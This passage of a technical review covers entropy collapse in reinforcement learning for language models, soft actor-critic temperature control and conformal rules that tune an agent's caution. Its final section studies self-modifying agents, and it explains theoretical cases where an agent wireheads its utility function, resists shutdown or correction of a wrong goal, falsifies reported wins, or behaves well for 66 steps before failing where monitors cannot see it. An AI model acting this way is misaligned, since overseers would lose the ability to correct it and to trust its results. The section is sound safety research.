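| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |

The gains are modest for the smaller model and substantial for the larger one. The ranking of the two new methods at 7B means little, because Clip-Cov is slightly ahead on a simple mean of the seven scores.

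After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high, yet KL-Cov reached higher accuracy. The fitted formula links higher entropy to lower accuracy, so it describes only runs in which nobody intervenes, and a designer cannot use it to choose a target entropy. Cui and colleagues saw no relation between the entropy they maintained and accuracy, and they leave open whether a best value exists.

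Later experience with Clip-Cov is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, recommends it but warns that it does not hold entropy at a target. In one run with Clip-Cov, accuracy improved early but response length later collapsed. In a run without it, entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged.

Yu and colleagues report a worse failure, in which a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, within 400 steps and did not recover. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Because nearly every answer was wrong, most updates contained no differences in reward to learn from. High entropy would not have restored those differences unless it also produced some correct answers.

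### When low entropy is harmless

That failure was part of a comparison of six training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Across the other runs, Yu and colleagues found that final entropy did not predict accuracy. At 3B, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy, 27.75%, despite ending with one of the lowest entropies. At 7B, KL-Cov had the highest average. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its models scored 61% and 71% on MATH500. These scores show that a model can work well with very low entropy, but GTPO may have reduced accuracy, since the best 7B score on that test was 77.2%. Each method had only one run per model size, so small differences may be due to chance.

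Their explanation is that total entropy mixes several kinds of uncertainty. A model can lose entropy by dropping wrong answers, by wording the same solution more uniformly, or by abandoning correct ways to solve a problem. They measured the last of these with the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategy distribution among valid solutions. If a model uses three strategies in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number is 2.8. If the shares change to 90%, 8% and 2%, it falls to 1.5, even if every solution is still correct.

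The number of strategies fell to some degree in every trained model where this could be measured. Wrong answers also had higher token entropy than correct ones, so training that makes a model more accurate will tend to lower its entropy even if the model keeps all its strategies.

Other work supports the view that low entropy can be harmless or even useful. According to *ERR+* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that minimising entropy alone improved reasoning accuracy. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that on several tasks, saved versions of a model with lower entropy were easier to monitor, meaning that an observer could better follow what the model was doing from its written reasoning. The correlation between entropy and monitorability was about −0.82 for one small model on medical questions. Both quantities change during training, so the correlation does not show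 that lower entropy caused the improvement.

Low entropy does not guarantee a gain either. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), a model with one billion parameters lost much of its entropy without performing better. The paper suggests that a model that starts with weak reasoning may settle into repetitive behaviour.

The harm from collapse is most likely to appear when someone samples many answers and needs only one to be right. A model with a 5% chance of solving a hard problem succeeds at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. If training cuts that chance to 0.1%, the 96% drops to 6%, though accuracy on a single attempt falls by less than five points. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the 7B model with the best single-answer score solved 92.6% of problems within 64 attempts, while two others solved 94.0% and 94.8%.

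### Holding entropy at a target

Robotics researchers had already found a way to regulate entropy. In soft actor-critic, an algorithm for learning continuous movements, the agent maximises its reward plus α times its policy entropy. The weight α, called the temperature, sets how much reward the agent will give up to act less predictably. In the first version, the designer had to choose α for each task, and a poor choice could badly reduce performance.

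The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. If two actions differ in value by Δ, the best policy at temperature α chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/α)). A 90 to 10 split requires α = 0.455 when Δ is 1 and α = 4.55 when Δ is 10. Rewards also change as the agent improves, so no fixed α is likely to suit all of training.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, let the designer choose a minimum average entropy, H̄, instead. The algorithm adjusts α to minimise

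J(α) = average of [−α·log π(a) − α·H̄] = α·(H − H̄).

The slope of this expression is H − H̄, so with step size λ the update rule is

new α = α − λ·(H − H̄), with α never below 0.

α rises when entropy is below the target, which makes the agent explore more, and falls when entropy is above it. This is a target-rate rule with entropy as the measured rate.

Take Δ = 1, λ = 0.1 and a target of 0.325, the entropy of a 90 to 10 split. At α = 0.2, the best policy has an entropy of only 0.04, so α rises by 0.028. At α = 1, the entropy is 0.58, so α falls by 0.026. The fixed point is α = 0.455, and it is stable because entropy increases with α.

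This calculation assumes that the policy adapts fully to each value of α. In practice, the algorithm only partly adjusts the policy before changing α again. Haarnoja and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence theory does not cover neural networks, but the method worked in their experiments. In simulated movement tasks, with five runs per method, the automatic version did well across all the environments without separate tuning of α. A four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training.

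The designer still has to choose the target entropy. A common choice is minus the number of action dimensions. For example, *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) used −18 for an underwater vehicle controller with 18 outputs. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions because it measures the spread of a density. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has entropy ln w, so a target of −1 per dimension corresponds to a width of about 0.37, which is just under a fifth of the range if actions run from −1 to 1.

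### Targets that the agent cannot reach

The temperature has no fixed point if the target entropy is higher than the maximum possible. With two actions, entropy cannot exceed 0.693. If the target is 0.8, then H − H̄ is at most −0.107, and with λ = 0.1, α rises by at least 0.0107 at every update. After 1,000 updates, α is above 10, and an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 picks the better one only about 52% of the time. The temperature keeps growing, and rewards have less and less influence on what the agent does.

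If entropy stays above the target whatever the temperature, α falls to zero and stays there. This can be harmless. For example, when two actions are equally good, the agent may keep choosing both without any bonus, so the minimum-entropy condition is met and zero is the correct weight. It is a problem if the designer sets the target at or below zero for discrete actions, because the entropy of a discrete choice cannot be negative. The bonus then disappears, and nothing in the update rule prevents the policy from collapsing.

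Even a reachable target has a drawback, because the rule keeps the agent exploring whether or not it has anything left to learn. An agent held at a 90 to 10 split between two actions takes the worse one a tenth of the time, indefinitely. Haarnoja and colleagues reduce this problem by constraining only the average entropy over situations, so the agent can choose almost deterministically where the best action is clear and explore more elsewhere.

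Some methods for language models borrow this idea. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests a version that adjusts the weight of an entropy bonus to keep entropy above a threshold. One threshold it tests is 0.3657, the model's entropy on 1,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also sets a lower bound on entropy for models that learn from few examples. The random tokens in the earlier example would account for almost half of the 0.3657 threshold, so a model could get much of the way to such a target without generating any new solutions.

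### Exploration in training and exploration in use

Entropy collapse happens because a training program changes a model's weights to make rewarded tokens more likely. It can happen even if no part of the process treats entropy as a setting.

Once training ends, the weights are usually fixed, and the operator controls randomness separately through a sampling temperature, which rescales the trained model's probabilities. This temperature is different from the α of soft actor-critic. Cui and colleagues trained their models at a sampling temperature of 1, but tested them at 0.6 on some problem sets and always took the most likely token on the others. If one of two options has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1, its probability drops to 2.5% at 0.6. Haarnoja and colleagues also removed the randomness used in training when they tested their agents, by having them take the average action.

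An agent that adjusts its own exploration while in use would need a further rule that turns outcomes into a new sampling temperature or a new share of unfamiliar options to try. The measurements of collapse do not show how fast such a rule would act or where it would settle. The covariance formula applies only if the rule also changes the probabilities of individual actions according to their advantages.

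The result on baselines does carry over to rules that change those probabilities in use. Suppose a purchasing agent becomes more likely to use a supplier after each acceptable delivery from it. If all suppliers are acceptable, the agent may end up using only whichever one it tried first. Comparing each delivery with the average so far would weaken this effect, and reserving a small share of orders for other suppliers would keep providing information about them. A target for exploration would also behave as it does in soft actor-critic, including when the agent cannot reach it.

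The two processes also differ in how easily an operator can reverse them. The operator can restore a sampling temperature at once, but doing so only partly compensates for collapse in the weights. With two options, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises a probability of 1% to about 9%, but it raises a probability that training has reduced to one in a million to only about one in a thousand. The higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely.

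## Caution adjusted to hold a target rate of losses

A target-rate rule can regulate losses, not only entropy, by making the agent more cautious after each loss and slightly less cautious after each safe step. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a rule keeps the average loss close to the chosen rate if some setting is cautious enough. This holds even if an adversary chooses the events the agent faces.

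Let λ be the agent's caution, such as how strongly a robot avoids people. After each step, the agent records a loss between 0 and 1 and applies the update rule

new λ = λ + η·(loss − ε),

where ε is the target rate and η is the step size. Here a higher λ always means more caution. The original paper mostly uses the opposite sign, so that a higher λ means bolder decisions.

With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, a loss of 1 adds 0.095 to the agent's caution, and a safe step subtracts 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel the increase from one loss, so caution stays the same on average when one step in 20 brings a loss. The autonomy example used the same rule with autonomy in place of caution. Its steps of 0.01 and 0.04 correspond to η = 0.05 and ε = 0.2.

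### Why the average loss stays near the target

The proof begins by adding up the updates. If caution starts at λ₁, then after t steps

λ = λ₁ + η·(total loss − ε·t).

Rearranging this gives

average loss = ε + (λ − λ₁)/(η·t).

This equation is true for any sequence of losses. For example, if caution has risen by 2 after 1,000 steps with η = 0.1, the average loss must have been 0.05 + 0.02, or 7%. The average can stay above the target only if caution keeps rising, so the proof requires an upper limit on caution.

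The ceiling comes from a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call eventual safety. An agent is eventually safe if there is a caution level λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever caution stays at or above λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens during them. The K steps allow for agents that cannot become safe immediately, such as a robot that needs time to change course.

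If this condition holds and caution starts no higher than λ_safe + η, caution never exceeds λ_safe + K·η. A proof by contradiction starts from the first time caution exceeds this bound.

1. One update raises caution by at most η, so caution was above λ_safe throughout the previous K steps.
2. By eventual safety, the average loss over those K steps was at most ε.
3. The K updates therefore added up to zero or less, so caution was at least as high K steps earlier.
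4. Caution had then already passed the ceiling before the first time it did so, which is impossible.

Eventual safety enters only at step 2. Putting the ceiling into the equation for the average loss gives the theorem:

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K]/t.

If caution starts at 0, λ_safe is 1 and K is 5, the bracket equals 15, so the agent can incur at most 15 losses beyond its 5% allowance, however long it runs. Its average loss is at most 20% after 100 steps, 6.5% after 1,000 and 5.15% after 10,000.

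Below λ_safe, the theorem lets the loss rate vary with caution in any way, so more caution need not make losses rarer. The autonomy example needed a slope of the right sign to settle at a stable fixed point, but here the average loss stays bounded even if caution never settles.

The proof sets no lower limit on caution. Over 10,000 steps without a loss, caution falls by 50. If the environment then turns hostile, the agent can suffer about 526 losses in a row before its caution returns to its starting level, and its average loss over the whole period will still be 5%.

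A lower limit on caution prevents this and keeps the guarantee, because it can only make the agent more cautious than the formula would. An upper limit below λ_safe can break the guarantee. Leakage, another remedy from flight control, would shift the average loss away from ε.

### A robot, a conveyor belt and a trading program

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations. In the first, a robot had to cross a busy area among pedestrians whose movements came from a video in the Stanford Drone Dataset. The robot repeatedly predicted where people would walk and planned a path that balanced progress towards its goal against distance from them. The robot's caution was the weight it gave to distance from people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

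| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Average distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | yes | 4.1 m | 0.16 m |
| Avoids adaptive prediction sets (fastest of three runs) | 24.7 s | yes | 4.8 m | 0.79 m |
| Target-rate rule, η = 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 3.3 m | 0.61 m |
| Target-rate rule, η = 100 | 17.4 s | no | 3.8 m | 1.14 m |
| Target-rate rule, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 3.6 m | 1.27 m |
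| Fixed at high caution | never arrived | no | 6.3 m | 2.27 m |

With a large enough step size, the rule was the only method that reached the goal without a collision. But every planner in the table met the 2-metre target, including the one that ignored people, so the guarantee on the average can't explain why some runs were safe. A more likely reason is that a large step size raised the robot's caution quickly when someone came close. The results come from a single scene with one start and one goal.

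In the second simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and more caution meant a slower belt. At full speed, the robot would attempt about ten grasps per step and fail at 20% of them. It would meet the target failure rate of 5% at a quarter of full speed, where it would attempt about five grasps per step. Slowing the belt that much would reduce successful grasps from about 8 to 4.75 per step.

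In 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the rule kept average failures within the target and did as well as a controller that was given the right speed from the start. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms exceeded the target. One was designed to maximise successful grasps, and the other was designed to minimise failures but learned slowly.

The third simulation tested a program that could trade a stock every hour for five years. It bought or short-sold only when its predicted range of returns was entirely above or below zero, and widening the range made it more cautious. The target was to lose no more than 25% a year on losing trades, without counting gains on the others. The program stayed within this limit with both a useful predictor and a misleading one. With the useful predictor, its returns were second only to those of a strategy that traded on every prediction and broke the limit. Other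 strategies earned more with the misleading predictor, which is consistent with the theorem because it limits losses but doesn't guarantee profit.

### Where the guarantee stops

For some agents, no caution setting brings losses down to the target rate. Suppose losses occur on 8% of steps however cautious the agent is, perhaps because other people cause them. With a target of 5% and η = 0.1, caution keeps rising by an average of 0.003 per step. If caution has a maximum, such as a stationary belt, the agent reaches it and stays there.

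Stopping is safe for the conveyor belt and the trading program, but a robot that stands still in a crowd can be hit. When Huriot and Sibai (2024) applied the theory to robots that move among other agents, in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, they therefore had to add the assumption that errors in the predicted movements have an upper limit. This ensures that a cautious enough controller exists. Their bound limits the average gap between the safety constraint calculated from predictions and the one calculated from actual movements, so it does not directly limit the number of collisions.

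An agent that refuses every task may meet the target and be useless. If idle steps count as safe, each one lowers caution by 0.005 until the agent acts again. A learner that gives up a risky option after bad luck has no similar mechanism to make it try again. An agent that updates its caution only after it acts can also stop permanently.

The rule controls recorded losses, so missing records raise the true rate, just as unrecorded failures raised the agent's autonomy in the first example. If the agent records a fraction r of its losses and counts the rest as safe steps, the recorded rate is r times the true rate, and the true rate settles at ε/r. With a 5% target, the true rate is 10% if the agent records half of its losses and 25% if it records a fifth. If it records fewer than 5% of them, caution falls without limit, because the recorded rate would stay below the target even if every step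 were a loss.

Missing outcomes do less harm if the agent skips the update when it doesn't know what happened and losses are as likely to be missing as successes. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) develops a related rule for learners that only sometimes see the correct answer. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a correction that divides each update by the probability of observing the outcome. If that probability is one half, a recorded loss adds 0.19 to caution and a recorded safe step subtracts 0.01. The correction doesn't help when people report failures less often than successes and nobody knows by how much.

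Finally, controlling the average loss does not protect against a single catastrophic loss. If the loss scale stops at 1, a fatal crash counts the same as any other full loss. If the designer scores the crash at 1,000 instead, the term K in the theorem becomes 1,000·K. In the earlier example, the bracket would rise from 15 to 5,010, which would allow five crashes beyond the normal allowance. Under either scoring, the rule raises caution only after the first crash.

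### Prediction sets that become unlimited or empty

The rule resembles an earlier one that Gibbs and Candès (2021) designed for forecasts in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their forecaster gives a prediction set, such as a range for tomorrow's stock volatility, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. It bases the width of the range on past errors, so if the errors grow, the range will contain fewer than 90% of outcomes.

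Let c be the share of past errors that the range is wide enough to cover, so that a higher c means more caution. With a target miss rate of ε,

new c = c + η·(miss − ε),

where miss is 1 if the true value falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. (Gibbs and Candès write the rule for 1 − c.)

Although c stands for a share, it can leave the range from 0 to 1. With η = 0.005 and ε = 0.1, a miss at c = 0.999 raises c to 1.0035. No finite range is wide enough for a value above 1, so the forecaster gives an unlimited set. This set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss, so c falls by 0.0005 per step and is back at 1 after seven steps. If c drops below 0, the set is empty and always misses, which raises c again. Therefore c stays between −η and 1 + η.

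The forecaster thus has a safe setting by construction, unlike an agent that must act. It also has a setting that always fails, so Gibbs and Candès can bound the miss rate on both sides. After t steps, its distance from ε is at most

[max(c₁, 1 − c₁) + η]/(η·t),

where c₁ is the starting value of c. With c₁ = 0.9, this equals 181/t. After 1,000 forecasts, the guarantee allows a miss rate of up to 28%, and after 10,000 it allows between 8.2% and 11.8%.

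Forecasts can meet the target without being useful. A forecaster that gave an unlimited set nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would miss exactly 10% of the time. In the robot simulation, the planner that steered around adaptive prediction sets had to stop whenever its set became unlimited. A mistaken forecast about someone far away could cause this, and pedestrians sometimes walked into the stationary robot.

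Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on real data. When they used it to forecast the volatility of 12 stocks, the miss rate over two-year windows stayed near 10% for all of them. With a fixed c, the forecasts clearly failed for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting vote totals in about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. The fixed method missed far more often when results began to arrive from a new time zone, while the adaptive method's miss rate stayed near its target.

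Gibbs and Candès also derived a guide for the step size η. In a simplified model, the best η is proportional to the square root of how far the ideal c moves per step, so η should double if the environment drifts four times as fast. A larger η makes the sets fluctuate between too wide and too narrow.

### Limiting a new policy before it acts

Both rules learn from losses that have already happened. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the limit before a new policy acts. The agent starts with a safe policy, whose loss rate is already acceptable, and a new policy optimised for reward. The method limits how much more likely each action can be under the deployed policy than under the safe one.

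If the safe policy gives an action probability p₀ and the new one gives it probability p, the deployed policy gives it a probability proportional to

min(p, β·p₀).

A higher cap β means less caution, whereas a higher λ means more. For example, suppose the safe policy chooses an experimental action 2% of the time and the new policy chooses it 60% of the time. The action fails in 20% of cases, and the usual alternative fails in 1%.

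| Cap β | Experimental action chosen | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33% | 7.3% |
| None | 60% | 12.4% |

The agent can estimate the loss rate at any cap without being given these failure rates, because it has the probability of each action under each policy. It reweights the outcomes of past actions, so an action that the capped policy would take ten times as often counts ten times as much. The method also adds an imaginary observation with the worst possible loss, to allow for the outcome not yet observed. It then raises β from the safest value and stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds the target. In the example, a 5% target would allow a cap of about 5, or somewhat less with the imaginary observation included.

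Prinster and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1 and a target of at most one half, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

ε + (1 − ε)·s.

Here s is the relative change in the chosen cap from replacing one past observation with another. With a target of 5% and s = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%.

This guarantee applies from the first deployment, so the agent can be cautious without first incurring losses. Unlike the target-rate rule, it assumes that the safe policy really is safe and that the mix of situations stays stable. The proof also uses exact weights that would take too much computation, so in practice the method approximates them. The guarantee again holds on average, this time over situations and past data, so it does not establish whether a particular action is safe. An action that the safe policy never takes remains forbidden at any cap, because β times zero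 is zero.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which an agent's choices affect its later data. In the first, a learner chose which records to add to its training data, and some records were off limits. The method kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets while prediction errors fell. In some cases, errors were lower than without any limit.

In the second task, a small language model proposed sequences for a test problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. Control slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer trials, but only when the target allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail. Allowing that many failures may be reasonable when trials are easy to run on a computer, but we can infer little from this result about settings where a failure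 has serious consequences.

### Late reports

A loss may be discovered long after the decision that caused it, and late corrections can overshoot, as large batches of changes did in the autonomy example.

Suppose that with prompt reports, the average update removes a fraction b of the departure from the fixed point. For the caution rule, b is η times the amount by which the loss rate falls per unit of caution. If reports arrive D steps late and b is small, the fixed point remains stable only if

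b·D < π/2, or about 1.57.

With η = 0.1 and a loss rate that falls by 0.5 per unit of caution, b is 0.05 and the loop settles if the delay is below about 31 steps. In the autonomy example, where b was 0.015, the limit is about 105 actions. With longer delays, the setting swings back and forth around the fixed point. Halving η doubles the limit but halves the speed of adjustment. A looser bound on average loss can still hold during these swings, because caution overshoots only by the updates made while loss reports are delayed.

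A designer can also split the rule into several copies. If reports arrive five steps late, one copy handles steps 1, 6 and 11, the next handles steps 2, 7 and 12, and so on, so each copy has its last outcome before its next turn. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the delayed forecasting rule has this structure. The long-run guarantee still holds, but a delay of D steps makes the bound D times as loose. With a ten-step delay, 181/t becomes 1,810/t. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proposes the same split for a learner that must request outcomes.

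Reports of failures may also arrive sooner than reports of successes, for example because users complain at once but rarely send praise. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends its analysis to this case, allowing when a report arrives to depend on the outcome as long as a separate condition on whether it arrives at all is met.

In simulations, El Halabi and Brandt found that the effect of a delay depends mainly on how long past errors remain informative. Delay made no difference when successive errors were independent. When each error resembled the previous one, large step sizes worked best if the delay was much shorter than that period, and the best step size fell sharply once the delay was about as long. After sudden changes, longer delays led to more severe bursts of misses, which a long-run average can hide, but the bursts did not consistently last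 longer.

Delay can also destabilise a whole population. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) simulated 240 agents that each chose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brought a higher reward but a larger penalty if the agent was punished. An institution made punishment more likely as overall activity rose, but it acted on out-of-date information. Itkin ran each condition 50 times for 500 steps and called a run "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were radical at some point in its second half. Even in these runs, the average share of radicals over that half never exceeded 30%, so "runaway" here means large swings rather than unlimited growth.

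Without delay, agents that reacted directly to the latest signal were stable in every run. With a delay of four steps, 80% of their runs ran away, and with eight or more, 96% did. Agents that learned from their accumulated rewards did better under delay, with 18% of runs running away at four steps and 66% at 20. Agents that ignored the signal never ran away. Itkin attributes the learners' resilience to their memory of past punishment. The stability condition suggests a simpler explanation, that they respond more slowly.

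In a further experiment with a delay of six steps, Itkin let the institution learn how strongly to punish.

| Agents and institution | Stable | Oscillating | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the signal, fixed punishment strength | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Agents learn, fixed punishment strength | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Agents learn, institution learns | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The learning institution seems to turn some runaway cases into milder oscillation, but Itkin treats this as exploratory because 50 runs per condition give limited statistical power. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the runaway share runs from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 5. The shares also depend on the choice of a 40% threshold. For agents that reacted directly to the signal with a delay of 20 steps, the runaway share was 100% with a threshold of 30% and 64% with a threshold of 50%.

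## Agents able to rewrite their own goals and decision rules

The agents in the earlier sections could change a setting, but not the rule for updating it or the standard for judging outcomes. An agent that can edit its own program could change those too. It might delete the rule that makes it more cautious after a loss, or swap a demanding goal for one that every outcome satisfies.

Most research on agents that can rewrite their own goals is mathematical. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still has it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a theorem and showed when the argument fails.

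### Actions that choose the next version of the agent

In their model, an agent takes one action per step and then receives an observation. Its policy picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. Each action has two parts:

action at step t = (world action, πₜ₊₁).

The world action might be a chess move. The policy πₜ₊₁ will control the agent at the next step, and the agent can leave itself unmodified by choosing its current policy. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function, uₜ₊₁, and then acts to maximise it. A utility function scores each step from 0 to 1, based on the history up to that point.

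An agent counts as self-modifying here only if it replaces its policy with another. Ordinary learning does not qualify. For example, an agent that becomes more cautious after each loss is still following the same policy, which already specifies how its caution depends on past losses.

Utility k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as utility now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent that scores 1 at every step therefore has a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any agent can attain. This maximum is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

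### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. A realistic agent calculates the value of an action as

the expected value of [uₜ + γ·(the value, by uₜ, of continuing under πₜ₊₁)].

A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts its behaviour from the policy it will actually have. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function, but assumes its present policy will remain in effect whatever changes it makes. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.

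Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent averages 0.6 per step while it plays to win. After the command it would have no reason to play well, and would average 0.1 per step by its original standard. (These numbers are invented.)

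| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for a good move now and 0.9 for the poor moves that follow.

The hedonistic agent submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy that always selects the "always 1" function has the highest possible hedonistic value, 1/(1 − γ). This goal is a degenerate setting, since the agent no longer has any reason to prefer one outcome to another. It is also hard to leave, because returning to chess would cut the agent's score from 10 to 6. In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its perfect score and may be hard to stop, while in milder cases it does not care whether anyone shuts it down.

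The ignorant agent has no incentive to change its goal or to avoid changing it. It could accidentally damage its own program because it doesn't account for how the damage would affect its later actions.

### When a realistic agent keeps its goal

The main theorem concerns realistic agents. It assumes that the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic standard. It also assumes that self-modifications have no direct effect on the agent's observations or on its utility. Then, after any history h that the agent's own choices lead to, the policy in charge chooses as well as π₁ would have, judged by the original utility function:

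Q₁(h, action chosen by πₜ) = Q₁(h, action chosen by π₁),

where Q₁ is the realistic value calculated with u₁.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than π₁, and an optimal policy would not select it. The next policy must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it.

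The agent can still make harmless changes, such as installing a faster program that makes the same choices. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had proved a weaker result for agents that modify themselves only if they strictly gain from it. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

They call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because its value function measures exactly what the designer wanted. The hard part is building an agent that calculates this value. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), common learning algorithms do not calculate it. Model-free agents, which learn the worth of actions without a model of the world, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning and similar methods do not predict how a modification would change the agent's later policy.

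The theorem also does not rule out other ways to get an easy score. A realistic chess agent would not rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

A stable goal is not always desirable either. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with an agent initially rewarded for gathering rocks. If the agent plans for possible changes to its reward function, it stays away from the user and the function's parameters and keeps gathering rocks.

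Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because trying actions at random usually lowers expected utility according to its current beliefs. Any false belief that exploration would have corrected then becomes permanent. The learners who gave up a risky option after bad luck ended up in a similar position, but this agent would do so deliberately.

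*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that an agent might change its utility function to make others treat it better. For example, it might adopt a taste for revenge if rivals could inspect its program and would then leave it alone. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent's observations do not depend on its modifications.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to pursue any goal it has. This challenges the claim that every rational agent must rank all its actions, including a change of goal, by its present utility function. It does not contradict the theorem, which applies to agents that do rank their actions this way.

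### How a small error now permits a large loss later

No practical agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the first policy is only nearly optimal. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the expected discounted utility of its choice is at most ε below the best possible. They prove that if the agent meets this condition at the start, its expected loss at step t, compared with putting the first policy back in charge, is at most

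min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This happens because the agent discounts later harm. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹·δ at step 1. If the first policy's total error is at most ε, then γᵗ⁻¹·δ is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The second term in the formula caps the loss, because an agent cannot lose more than the total value available to it.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01, rises to 0.08 at step 21 and 0.68 at step 41, and reaches the full attainable value of 10 at about step 67. With γ = 0.99, it doubles every 69 steps instead of every 7, and reaches the attainable value of 100 at about step 918. Greater initial precision doesn't delay this much. With ε a million times smaller, the bound reaches those values at about steps 198 and 2,292.

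Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to the bound. It has two world actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and it moves from one policy to the next in a fixed sequence. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent takes the good action for 66 steps and the bad one forever after. Discounted to step 1, the loss is about 0.0095, which is less than ε, so the first policy qualifies as an ε-optimizer. Someone monitoring the agent's results would see no sign of the coming change during those 66 steps.

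A fixed program that came within ε of the best choice in every situation would not fail like this, because it would still be choosing actions at step 67. In the construction, the first policy would also do well if someone reinstated it at step 67, but it acts only once, and the error limit does not apply to its successors. The policy in use at step 66 makes a good move and then installs a successor that never earns anything again, which loses 9 of the 10 units still available. If every policy had to be within ε of the best when it acted, no loss would exceed ε.

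This suggests a remedy that the paper does not test: restoring the first policy at regular intervals. By the formula, restoring it every 22 steps would hold the loss to about 0.1 in this example, provided the original is still within ε of the best each time. But restoring it would also undo any useful changes, and the agent must be unable to rewrite the restoring mechanism.

The bound is an average over possible histories, so individual agents can fail much sooner. Suppose a particular first observation has a probability of 0.001. A successor that fails completely after that observation adds at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the expected loss, so a nearly optimal agent may install it at once. One agent in a thousand would then fail completely from the second step onward.

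### Errors of knowledge do not grow

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues then applies, so every later policy pursues the same mistaken objective as well as the first one did. The bound on the loss is therefore the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. It takes three forms:

- If the agent's utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
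- If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε, the loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).
- If it uses a discount factor γ that is lower than the correct one, γ*, the loss is at most about [2(γ*)ᵏ − 1]/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps after which γᵏ has fallen to one half.

The table compares the bounds for an error of 0.01.

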